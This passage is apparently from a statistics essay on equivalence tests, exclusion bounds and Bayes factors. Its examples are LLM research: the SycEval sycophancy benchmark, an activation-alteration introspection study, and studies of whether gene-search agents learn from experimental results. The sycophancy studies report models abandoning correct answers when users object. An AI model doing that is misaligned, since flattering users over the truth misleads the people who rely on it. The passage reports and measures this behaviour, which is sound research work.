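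Some designs can't show equivalence, whatever the observed gap. With five runs per condition and the spread in the recipe data, the 90 percent interval extends 3.5 points either side of the gap, so it would not fit inside a 3-point margin even if the gap were zero. With three runs per condition, the interval extends about 5.4 points either side, so it would not fit inside a 5-point margin either.

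### A confirmed null result and an unresolved one

In *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026) require an equivalence test or a Bayes factor before they report a null result; p > 0.05 alone is not enough. They examine SycEval, a benchmark of sycophancy, which is a model's tendency to give up a correct answer when the user objects. SycEval's objections end with an instruction to give a concise answer. They moved this instruction, word for word, from the objection to the original question and measured the change in how often the model adopted the user's position.

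For Llama-3.1-8B, the rate fell by 5.1 percentage points (p = 0.0025, 191 questions). For Qwen3-4B, it rose by 0.7 points (p = 0.49, 196 questions), and an equivalence test with a margin of 4.5 points, set in advance, was significant (p = 0.0415). The Qwen result is the only null result reported as confirmed.

The result is narrow, since the p-value would have been roughly 0.07 with a margin of 4 points. The margin is also generous by the paper's own standards, because an effect of 4.4 points would count as negligible for Qwen even though 5.1 points counts as an effect for Llama.

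The null result and the equivalence test also apply only to the overall rate, not to separate groups of questions. When Qwen's first answer was correct, it gave way 32.8 percent of the time with the instruction in the objection and 28.8 percent with it in the question. The overall rate was slightly higher with the instruction in the question, so the rate on the remaining questions must have risen.

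An earlier multiple-choice experiment had only 36 questions for Qwen3-4B. Moving a similar instruction lowered the model's rate of giving way by 7.8 points. The main text describes this drop as non-significant (p = 0.10), although one appendix table gives p = 0.017 for the same comparison. Gupta and colleagues attribute the equivalence bound of 15.2 points to the small number of questions and call the result "unresolved, not confirmed null".

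That caution was justified. The 36-question experiment used a compressed version of the model, and in a repeat with the full-precision version, the rate fell by 11.1 points (p = 0.0455). A paper that had reported the first result as "no effect" would have had to explain the second. The 15.2-point bound also shows why an equivalence margin shouldn't depend on the sample size. A bound that widens when there are fewer questions describes the precision of the experiment, and readers can't use it to judge which effects are small enough to ignore.

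#### Comparing one null result with one significant result

Gupta and colleagues point out that a significant result for Llama and a non-significant one for Qwen don't show that the position of the instruction matters more for Llama. They compared the two models directly on the 188 questions that both had answered, and found a difference of 6.1 points (p = 0.0475). This comparison is the evidence that the models differ, and it is much weaker than Llama's p-value of 0.0025 might suggest.

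If a second agent in the recipe experiment had a gap of 5 points, with the same standard error as the first agent's gap, its p-value would be about 0.03, compared with 0.069 for the first. The two gaps would differ by only 1 point, and the standard error of that difference would be 2.6 points, so the experiment would provide almost no evidence that the agents differ. A researcher using the shortcut might still report that the second agent uses its yields and the first doesn't.

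### Reporting the smallest effect that the data rule out

Researchers who can't agree on a margin can report an exclusion bound, which is the smallest margin that would have passed the equivalence test. With a large sample, it is

bound = |d| + 1.645 × SE

With few runs, a value from the t-distribution replaces 1.645. For the recipe data, the bound is 4 + 1.92 × 1.84, or about 7.5 points, which is the upper end of the 90 percent interval. The researcher can write that the data rule out effects larger than this, and readers can decide whether a bound of that size is small enough for their purposes.

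The bound is valid even though it comes from the data, provided that the researcher reports it as a bound. It becomes misleading if the researcher sees the 7.5, then declares any effect under 8 points negligible and claims that the runs show equivalence. Every experiment would pass an equivalence test if the researcher chose the margin this way. The researcher can judge equivalence only against a margin fixed in advance, because the bound itself only describes how large an effect the experiment has ruled out.

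Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, used this method to test whether language models can detect changes to their internal computation. Ferrara altered the activations of eight models, asked each model whether anything had changed, and compared its answers with those from sham runs, in which nothing had. Ferrara scored the answers by AUROC, the chance that a model reports a change more strongly in an altered run than in a sham run, with ties counted as half. A model that guesses scores 0.5.

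The largest set of trials had 11,216 pairs of runs from two of the models. The AUROC was about 0.5007, and the 95 percent interval for a related measure, d′, excluded zero (0.0017 to 0.0062). By the usual test, the models could detect the changes. But the data ruled out an advantage of more than 0.11 percentage points of AUROC at the 0.05 level, and of more than 0.15 points at the 0.0001 level. Ferrara notes that an AUROC of 50.1 percent means ordering about one extra case in a thousand correctly, which is useless for monitoring. Ferrara didn't fix a margin in advance, but it is hard to think of a use for an effect this small.

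#### Checking that there was something to find

Ferrara also showed that the experiment could have detected a model with this ability. Ferrara trained a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to report such changes, and it correctly identified all 100 altered runs and all 100 sham runs, so the questions and scoring worked. Probes trained on the activations of the two models distinguished altered runs from sham ones with 95.8 and 75.0 percent accuracy, so the alteration had a detectable effect inside the models. Without these checks, an AUROC of 0.5 could have meant that the changes were too weak to notice.

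#### What the bound leaves out

An exclusion bound accounts only for sampling error. Some models' answers didn't follow the required format, and Ferrara left those pairs out. Counting the unreadable answers as reports of no change would have moved d′ from 0.0039 to −0.1217. We don't know how those answers should count, so the bound makes the result look far more precise than it is.

The bound also doesn't apply equally to all eight models. A separate set of trials covered all eight but had only 508 usable pairs, and its interval for d′ was almost 20 times as wide, from −0.041 to 0.043. Some models had fewer than 100 pairs. The results give no sign that those models can detect the changes, but they are much less conclusive than the main bound.

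The choice of measure mattered even more. On nearly every trial, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered that nothing had changed, so its yes-or-no answers carried almost no information. But it stated lower confidence in that answer when its computation had been altered, and this confidence distinguished altered runs from sham ones with an AUROC of 0.647. Researchers who recorded only the answers would have seen a near-perfect null result and missed the alteration's clear effect on the model's reports, just as a score can hide reliance on a signal.

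### Bayes factors

A Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predicted the data. The version that measures support for the null hypothesis is

BF₀₁ = probability of the data if there is no effect / probability of the data if there is an effect

A Bayes factor of 5 means the data are five times as likely if there is no effect as if there is one, and 0.2 means the opposite. A value near 1 means the data are about equally likely either way. Unlike a p-value, a Bayes factor can therefore distinguish evidence for the null hypothesis from a lack of evidence.

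The difficulty is that "there is an effect" doesn't predict anything until the researcher says how large the effect might be. This is the prior. A simple choice is a bell-shaped curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of τ, so that small effects are more likely than large ones. If the standard error is treated as known, the Bayes factor is

BF₀₁ = √(1 + τ²/SE²) × exp( −½ × (d/SE)² × τ² / (τ² + SE²) )

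For the recipe data, d = 4 and SE = 1.84. Changing only the prior gives the following:

| Prior standard deviation, τ | BF₀₁ | What the data favour |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 0.36 | An effect, by 2.7 to 1 |
| 20 points | 1.06 | Neither |
| 50 points | 2.6 | No effect, by 2.6 to 1 |

The same ten runs can support either hypothesis. A wide prior expects effects of 30 or 40 points, so it predicts a 4-point gap poorly, and the null hypothesis looks better by comparison. A standard deviation of 50 makes no sense for scores between 0 and 100, but the table shows why a very wide prior isn't a neutral choice. (Allowing for the uncertainty in a standard error based on five runs would raise all three values by about a third, which wouldn't change the pattern.)

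A researcher who reports a Bayes factor should therefore state the prior, explain it and show the result for several other reasonable priors. If the conclusion depends on the prior, as it does here, the data are too weak to settle the question.

Gupta and colleagues report Bayes factors for three null results. The factor for the effect on Qwen3-4B of moving the instruction was 11.89, which agrees with their equivalence test. The other two factors come from a test of whether Llama-3.1-8B gives way more often when the objection names an answer. Gupta and colleagues expected no effect when the objection already named the answer elsewhere. The rate of giving way rose by 5.9 points with one type of objection (Bayes factor 2.64, which they call inconclusive) and by 4.3 points with another (3.95, which they describe as favouring the null).

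That last result came from only 28 usable questions and had an equivalence bound of 9 points. The bound doesn't contradict the Bayes factor, which compares an effect of exactly zero with a range of possible effects and can favour zero even when an effect of several points is still possible. In a very large sample, a Bayes factor may instead strongly favour an effect that is too small to matter. A researcher therefore still needs an interval and a margin to find out whether an effect is negligible.

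A Bayes factor also isn't the probability that the null hypothesis is true, which depends on how likely the null hypothesis seemed beforehand. A factor of 11.89 in favor of no effect would raise the probability of no effect to 92 percent if it started at 50 percent, and to 75 percent if it started at 20 percent.

### Whether anyone can show that an effect is absent

An experiment can measure an effect without proving its exact value. Some researchers object that an experiment can never prove a negative, and this is true of an effect of exactly zero, because no finite number of runs can distinguish zero from a thousandth of a point. The same limit applies to every other exact value. For example, no experiment could prove that shuffling the yields lowers the score by exactly 4 points.

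Almost any change to a prompt has some slight effect on a language model's output, so asking whether the effect is exactly zero is the wrong test. People usually want to know whether the effect is large enough to matter, and an experiment can answer that.

The stronger version of the objection is that a model might rely on a signal in a way the experiment didn't examine. No equivalence test can rule this out, as Qwen's stated confidence showed. Limiting the claim to what the experiment covered avoids this problem. Enough runs could support the claim "Shuffling the yields changes this agent's final score by less than 5 points in searches of twenty attempts", but "Language models do not learn from experimental results" would need evidence from many models, tasks and measures.

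### What each result allows a researcher to write

The following table uses a margin of 5 points, fixed in advance, and assumes that the positive control worked. The fifth row shows the ten-run experiment, and the sixth shows the same experiment with two runs per condition. The intervals in the other rows are invented.

| 95% interval | 90% interval | Permitted sentence |
|---|---|---|
| 6 to 12 | 6.5 to 11.5 | "Shuffling the yields lowered the score by more than our margin of 5 points." |
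| 1 to 9 | 1.7 to 8.3 | "Shuffling the yields lowered the score, but we cannot tell whether the effect exceeds 5 points." |
| 0.8 to 3.2 | 1 to 3 | "Shuffling the yields lowered the score, but by less than 5 points, which we consider negligible." |
| −2.5 to 3.5 | −2 to 3 | "We detected no effect on the score, and any effect is smaller than 5 points for this agent and task." |
| −0.4 to 8.4 | 0.5 to 7.5 | "We detected no effect on the score, but the yields could be worth as much as 8 points." |
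| −11.6 to 19.6 | −6 to 14 | "The experiment was too imprecise to show whether the yields help, harm or make no difference." |

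## A worked dispute: do models that plan experiments learn from the results?

The recipe agent is invented, but biologists have built agents that work the same way. BioDiscoveryAgent (Roohani and colleagues, 2024) prompts a language model to choose which genes to switch off in a cell, shows it the results and prompts it to choose the next set. To test whether this agent learns from its results, Gupta, Hartford and Liu (2025), in *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, gave it permuted ones, and concluded that such agents show "no sensitivity to experimental feedback". (This is not the Gupta who studied sycophancy.) Six months later, Wainrib and colleagues, at the company Owkin, ran a similar test with newer models and found that feedback raised the number of discoveries by 44 percent.

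### Fifteen comparisons with permuted results

Gupta and colleagues used five datasets. For each one, laboratories had already switched off more than 18,000 genes one at a time and measured the effect on some property of the cell, such as how much of an immune-signalling protein it makes. The agent's task was to find hits, which are genes with an effect above a threshold. It chose 128 genes in each of five rounds, and the researchers looked up the results instead of running new experiments. Its score was the total number of hits it found.

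In the altered condition, each gene appeared with the result of another gene. Because only about eight of the 128 genes are hits, a random permutation of the results still labels roughly 88 percent of the genes correctly. But only about one in sixteen of the genes labelled as hits is a real hit, so an agent that followed its hits would mostly follow false leads.

The table shows the average number of hits with true results minus the average with permuted results. Each average comes from five runs.

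| Model | IL2 | IFNG | Carnevale | Sanchez | Sanchez Down | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +2.4 | −7.0 | +0.8 | −7.6 | −1.4 | −2.6 |
| Qwen-2-7B | +4.2 | −6.2 | −1.8 | +2.2 | −9.4 | −2.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | +1.8 | −0.6 | +1.8 | −2.2 | −5.8 | −1.0 |
| Mean | +2.8 | −4.6 | +0.3 | −2.5 | −5.5 | −1.9 |

The agents found more hits with true results than with permuted ones in only six of the fifteen comparisons. If the agents had been learning, permuted results should have reduced their hits, both by withholding real leads and by supplying false ones.

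For the Claude row, Gupta and colleagues ran the agent themselves because they could not reproduce the scores its creators had published. On the Sanchez dataset, the creators reported 60.7 hits and Gupta and colleagues got 31.6, possibly because Anthropic had updated the model. That gap is three times the largest difference in the table.

Gupta and colleagues ran the permuted condition with only these three models and only on genes. They also tested newer models, such as Claude 4 Sonnet, and searches for molecules, but not with permuted results, so the evidence for their general conclusion about language models is narrower than the abstract suggests.

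### What five runs could have detected

Neither the results tables nor the appendices on prompts and experimental setup give a standard deviation or a significance test. A reader therefore has to assume a spread to work out what the experiment could have found. In the similar searches by Wainrib and colleagues, the standard deviation between repeated runs of language-model agents ranged from 0.8 to 9.0 hits, depending on the target and the agent. With five runs per condition, this gives:

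| Assumed standard deviation | 95% interval for one difference | Minimum detectable effect | As a share of 41 hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hits | ±2.9 | 4.0 hits | 10% |
| 4 hits | ±5.8 | 8.1 hits | 20% |
| 6 hits | ±8.8 | 12.1 hits | 30% |
| 8 hits | ±11.7 | 16.2 hits | 39% |

(The agents found 41 hits on average with permuted results.)

The fifteen differences have a standard deviation of 4.3 hits. If the true effect of feedback were the same in every comparison, the differences would vary only because runs vary, and the standard deviation between runs would be about 4.3 / √(2/5) = 6.8 hits. If the true effect varies, the standard deviation between runs is probably smaller. At 6.8 hits, a single comparison could reliably detect only gains of about 14 hits or more, a third of the agents' average. None of the fifteen comparisons can show on its own that a model ignores its feedback.

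### Combining the comparisons

The fifteen comparisons are more informative when pooled. Gupta and colleagues did not pool them, but the following calculation does, using only their published averages.

The three models searched the same datasets, and their differences tend to agree. All three did better with true results on IL2 and worse on IFNG and Sanchez Down. It is therefore safer to average the models within each dataset and treat the five datasets as the observations. Their differences are 2.8, −4.6, 0.3, −2.5 and −5.5 hits, with a mean of −1.92 and a standard deviation of 3.45. The standard error is 3.45 / √5 = 1.54, and with 4 degrees of freedom the 95 percent interval is

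−1.92 ± 2.78 × 1.54, or about −6.2 to 2.4 hits.

An average benefit of more than 2.4 hits, or 6 percent, is therefore hard to reconcile with the data. With a standard deviation of 6.8 hits, the interval for a single comparison would extend almost 10 hits on either side of the estimate. Pooling the comparisons gives a narrower interval because the average uses 75 runs per condition instead of five, so chance errors in different comparisons partly cancel.

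Treating all fifteen differences as independent would give a narrower interval, −4.3 to 0.5, but that would be pseudoreplication. Even the five datasets may not be independent, because IL2 and IFNG come from one study and Sanchez Down is the Sanchez screen with only the decreases counted as hits. Averaging within each of the three original studies gives an interval of −7.1 to 4.0, which does not rule out a benefit of about 10 percent.

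The pooled estimate also assumes that the datasets resemble a random sample of gene searches and that their differences are roughly normal. It gives each hit the same weight, although five extra hits would be a larger proportional gain for Qwen, which found 28 on average with true results, than for Claude, which found 53. An average over three models could hide a benefit to one of them. For Claude alone, the interval is −4.9 to 2.9 hits, so a large benefit is unlikely there too.

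This evidence supports a weaker version of the paper's claim, which is that true results gave these three agents little or no average advantage over permuted ones. It doesn't formally demonstrate equivalence, because nobody set a margin in advance.

### A score is not the same as sensitivity

The number of hits measures whether feedback helps the agent, but "no sensitivity" suggests that feedback does not change what the agent does. Gupta and colleagues did not report how much permuting the results changed the agents' choice of genes.

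Their appendix contains a log of a related method, LLMNN, in which a model names five genes and a program tests the genes most similar to them. Here the model's choices clearly changed. In the second round, it chose the first five names in the list of hits it had just read. In a later round, after many ribosomal genes (parts of the cell's protein-making machinery) had turned out to be hits, four of its five choices were ribosomal genes. The prompt had told it to choose genes that gave hits, so it may only have been following instructions, but it still relied on the signal. The log covers one run of a different method, so it doesn't contradict the fifteen comparisons, but the agents in those comparisons may also have responded to their results without finding more hits.

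The experiment also needed evidence that the results contained useful information, and Gupta and colleagues provide some. Linear UCB, a standard statistical method that uses the results so far to predict which untested genes are promising, found between 51 and 110 hits per dataset, while random choice found between 24 and 35.

It is less clear whether the smaller models could have acted on the results. Llama and Qwen each found fewer hits than random choice on at least two of the five datasets, even when given true results. A model that can't beat random choice may be failing at something more basic than learning, such as naming valid genes that it hasn't already tested. A positive control could have checked this, for example by telling the agent which gene families contained many hits and seeing whether its score rose.

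### An experiment in which feedback helped

Wainrib and colleagues used data from Cell Painting, a technique that stains cells, photographs them and measures thousands of features of their appearance. For each of ten target features, an agent searched about 8,000 genes for those that significantly changed the feature when disabled, testing 100 genes in each of ten rounds. They ran every condition ten times per target, using two versions of the model Claude Sonnet.

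| What the agent read | Hits, Sonnet 4.5 | Hits, Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| No results | 20.1 | 20.4 |
| Permuted results | Not run | 18.4 |
| True results | 21.8 | 29.3 |
| True results, other effects of each gene and a running list of hypotheses | Not run | 31.4 |

Random choice found 11.0 hits. Sonnet 4.6 found 8.9 more hits with true results than with no results (99 percent interval 4.5 to 15.3), and 11.0 more than with permuted results (5.1 to 18.6). Most of the 11.0-hit difference between true and permuted results therefore came from accurate information, not from avoiding false leads. Gupta and colleagues had no condition without results, so they could not separate these two effects.

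Wainrib and colleagues say that permuted results harmed the agent, but the evidence for this is weaker. The average loss of 2.0 hits was not significant (p = 0.15). They call the loss significant on four targets, but their table gives p = 0.10 for one of them.

They averaged the ten runs for each target and used a sign-flip test on the ten averages, so the target was the unit of replication. Both gains had a p-value of 0.003 after correction for multiple comparisons. Both gains appeared on every target, and that consistency alone gives the lowest uncorrected p-value the test can produce with ten targets, however large or small the gains are.

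That consistency may be less impressive than it looks, because all ten targets are measured from the same images of the same disabled genes, and a gene that changes one feature often changes others. In one run that Wainrib and colleagues describe, six of the first seven hits also changed the texture of the cytoplasm, the material around the nucleus. The result is good evidence about features in this dataset but much weaker evidence about other kinds of experiment.

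#### How much the software did

A program found some of the patterns for the agent. Before each round, it took up to four letters from the start of each successful gene's name, counted how often each prefix occurred and added the five most common to the prompt. Related genes often have similar names, so these prefixes amounted to a list of promising families. The instructions also told the model to test other members of a family once one had worked.

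One run shows how testing more genes from the same family as a hit could help. The gene KLK4 was a hit in the sixth round. Two rounds later the agent tested ten more KLK genes, and three of them were hits. The strategy could also fail. After CHD4 was a hit in the first round, the agent tested four more CHD genes in the second, and none of them were hits.

Wainrib and colleagues write of this run that "name-prefix-driven exploitation accounts for the performance gap over the zero-shot agent", which saw no results. The permuted condition used the same kind of prompt, so it rules out the wording alone as the cause of the gain. But the experiment tests the model and the prefix counter together. To find out how much the model can infer from a plain list of results, they would have to repeat the experiment without the counter.

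### Whether the newer model really learned more

With Sonnet 4.5, the gain from feedback was not statistically significant. Wainrib and colleagues report it as 0.8 hits in their abstract, both in the paper and on the website of ICML, a machine-learning conference, but as 1.7 in their results section. The averages for the ten targets give 1.72, so 1.7 is right. They report the p-value as 0.32 in some places and 0.55 in another. An exact sign-flip test on the published averages gives 0.28 before correction, which fits 0.32 better.

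The abstract compares the gain of 0.8 hits for Sonnet 4.5 with a gain of 11.0 for Sonnet 4.6. The 11.0 comes from the more elaborate agent that kept a list of hypotheses, which was not run with Sonnet 4.5. With the same agent, the gains are 1.7 hits for Sonnet 4.5 and 8.9 for Sonnet 4.6.

Wainrib and colleagues did not test the difference between the two models' gains directly, but their table contains enough information to do so:

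| | F0 | F10 | F20 | F30 | F40 | F50 | F60 | F70 | F80 | F90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain, Sonnet 4.6 | 8.0 | 11.1 | 8.7 | 5.0 | 8.4 | 3.7 | 3.9 | 13.0 | 26.1 | 1.5 |
| Gain, Sonnet 4.5 | 1.3 | 7.6 | −0.3 | −2.7 | −0.3 | 1.0 | 2.0 | −2.5 | 10.3 | 0.8 |
| Difference | 6.7 | 3.5 | 9.0 | 7.7 | 8.7 | 2.7 | 1.9 | 15.5 | 15.8 | 0.7 |

Sonnet 4.6 gained more on every target, by an average of 7.2 hits (95 percent interval about 3.4 to 11.0, sign-flip test p = 0.002). The conclusion that the newer model benefited more was therefore right, although the published comparison did not establish it.

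The reason is less clear. Sonnet 4.5 often proposed genes that were not among the 8,000 available, and the software replaced them with random genes. With feedback, 45 percent of its proposals were invalid, compared with 9 percent for Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet 4.5's invalid proposals rose from none in the first round to about 60 percent from the sixth round on, when it had the most results to learn from.

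Many of the invalid names were real genes from the right families. The model may therefore have drawn sensible conclusions from its results without being able to act on them.

Assuming that random genes replaced every invalid proposal and were hits as often as in the random condition, a rough calculation puts the hit rate for Sonnet 4.5's valid choices at 3.1 percent with feedback and 2.5 percent without. For Sonnet 4.6, the rates are 3.1 and 2.1 percent. On this measure, feedback helped both models, and the gap between them is smaller. The comparison favors Sonnet 4.5, because a model that makes fewer valid choices uses up fewer of the easy hits. Still, its small gain in total hits is poor evidence that it couldn't learn from results. Wainrib and colleagues say that the upgrade changed too many abilities at once to credit the improvement to valid names alone.

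### Two further tests

*Biology-in-the-loop* (Edwards, De Brouwer and colleagues, 2026) revisited the question with 20 CRISPR screens, which disable many genes and record which ones matter. The agents again chose 100 genes in each of ten rounds. In the altered condition, they still saw which genes they had tested but not which were hits. The score is the number of hits divided by the number expected from random choice.

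| Model | With hit labels | Without hit labels | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 4.00 | 3.65 | 10% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.71 | 4.38 | 8% |

Removing the labels lowered the score of every language model that Edwards and colleagues tested this way, which supports Wainrib and colleagues' claim that newer models can learn from results. But the gains are much smaller than 44 percent. Most of the models' advantage over random choice remained without any outcomes, so that part must have come from prior knowledge of biology. This agrees with part of Gupta and colleagues' explanation.

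The agents never saw false labels, so these gains reflect only the value of accurate labels. However, the main results table gives averages over the 20 screens without intervals, so a gain of 8 percent could be uncertain.

Edwards and colleagues also trained a much smaller model, AssayFormer, on 1,349 earlier screens to teach it how to respond to results. It gained substantially more from the labels than the language models did. Using Gemini for the first three rounds and AssayFormer for the other seven raised the score to 5.67. The screens therefore contained information that the language models were not using.

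Zeng and Luo (2026), in *Does reflective LLM feedback survive a wet-lab-scale label budget?*, studied a search for protein mutations rather than genes. Their language model adjusted the settings of a separate program that predicts how mutations affect a protein, and it could also change how that program selected the next mutations to measure. Each search started with 96 measurements and added 96 more in each of six rounds. They ran the search on 36 protein datasets, with three seeds each, and used the datasets as the units of analysis.

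Zeng and Luo's main test compared the language model with random changes to the settings. They used Fisher's z, a transformed correlation, to measure how well the program ranked unseen mutations. The language model scored 0.008 lower, with a 95 percent interval for the difference of −0.034 to 0.018. An equivalence test with a preset margin of 0.02 was not significant either (p = 0.17). Zeng and Luo correctly conclude that they established neither an advantage nor equivalence.

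The interval's upper end is below the 0.02 margin, so the data rule out a benefit that large. The equivalence test failed because the data don't rule out a loss of the same size.

A language model could beat random changes through prior knowledge alone, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of feedback. In a more relevant comparison, which Zeng and Luo label exploratory, the model could make changes only once, at the start. Compared with this, repeated feedback changed the ranking score by −0.011 (interval −0.028 to 0.007) and had almost no effect on how well the program identified the best mutations. The one-time changes also drew on the first 96 measurements, so the comparison tests whether continued feedback adds anything, not whether the model can use results at all.

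The language model still helped in a narrower role. When the researchers always chose measurements at random and let the model change only the other settings, the ranking score was 0.043 higher than with no changes (interval 0.027 to 0.059). They did not run a one-chance version of that condition, so the benefit may have come from good initial advice.

A smaller experiment was also inconclusive. Chen, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *FGSS-BO*, permuted the feedback to one part of an optimiser that used GPT-4o mini. True feedback gave a better average final result and permuted feedback gave better average results during the search, but the intervals for both differences included zero.

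### What differed between the gene searches

The three studies of gene searches differ in so many ways that their results can't be compared directly.

| | Gupta and colleagues | Wainrib and colleagues | Edwards and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2-7B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 | Several, including GLM-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Data | Five datasets from three studies | Ten features of one image dataset | 20 screens |
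| Genes tested | 5 rounds of 128 | 10 rounds of 100 | 10 rounds of 100 |
| Altered condition | Permuted results | No results, permuted results | No hit labels |
| Change with true results | −5% | +44% compared with none, +60% compared with permuted (Sonnet 4.6) | +8% to +10% |

The model clearly matters. Using the same task and prompt, Wainrib and colleagues found a gain five times as large with Sonnet 4.6 as with Sonnet 4.5.

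How much feedback helps also depends on the task. With Sonnet 4.6 and the same prompt, feedback added 26.1 hits on one target and 1.5 on another. Wainrib and colleagues attribute this difference to gene families, since one hit makes the next easier to predict when related genes have similar effects. Their searches also lasted ten rounds instead of five, so the agent could respond to results nine times instead of four. Its lead over the agent without results grew during the search.

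Nobody has tested the effect of the prompt. Removing the prefix counter from Wainrib and colleagues' agent, or adding one to BioDiscoveryAgent, would show whether the counter explains part of the disagreement.

Wainrib and colleagues also suggest that their larger sample gave them enough power to find the effect. Sample size is a weak explanation for a difference this large. In Gupta and colleagues' experiment, a 60 percent gain over permuted results would have been about 25 hits. Even a single comparison with five runs per condition could have detected a gain of that size if the standard deviation was 8 hits or less, and the pooled interval easily excludes it.

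Sample size could matter much more for a gain like the one Edwards and colleagues found. On Gupta and colleagues' task, a gain of 8 to 10 percent would be three or four hits. The pooled comparison would probably have missed it, because it has 80 percent power only for an average effect of about six hits. The interval based on five datasets just excludes three hits, but the one based on three studies extends to 4.0. The older models may therefore also have learned a little from their results.

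### Why the later result does not overturn the earlier one

Gupta and colleagues' narrower claim is that three agents found about as many hits with permuted results as with true ones. Wainrib and colleagues did not run any of those models or use any of the same datasets, so their experiment can't show that this finding was wrong. Their result for Sonnet 4.5 is even compatible with the finding, since that model was newer than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and still had no significant gain.

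The broad claim is that language models trained to predict text and then refined with human feedback fail to learn from experimental results. The later evidence counts heavily against this. One model that clearly benefits from the results refutes a claim about all such models, unless its training differed in a way the claim was meant to exclude. Gupta and colleagues also wrote of "current" models, and a claim about the models of 2025 can stay true after better ones appear.

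Wainrib and colleagues draw the reverse inference, that learning from feedback appears only once a model is capable enough, and this is just as unsafe. Comparing two models from one company can show that the newer one gained more, but it can't show that a threshold exists or where it lies. The ability may have grown gradually, and Sonnet 4.5's invalid gene names could have hidden much of what it had learned.

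The most direct way to settle the dispute would be to run an older and a newer model on the same datasets with the same prompt, giving each true results, permuted results and no results. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2-7B are still publicly available, so either could serve as the older model. Gupta and colleagues' five datasets would be too few for a sign-flip test to reach significance, but Edwards and colleagues' 20 screens would be enough. Running both models five times on each screen under each of the three conditions would take 600 searches. Wainrib and colleagues paid about $1.50 per search, so the experiment would cost roughly $900.
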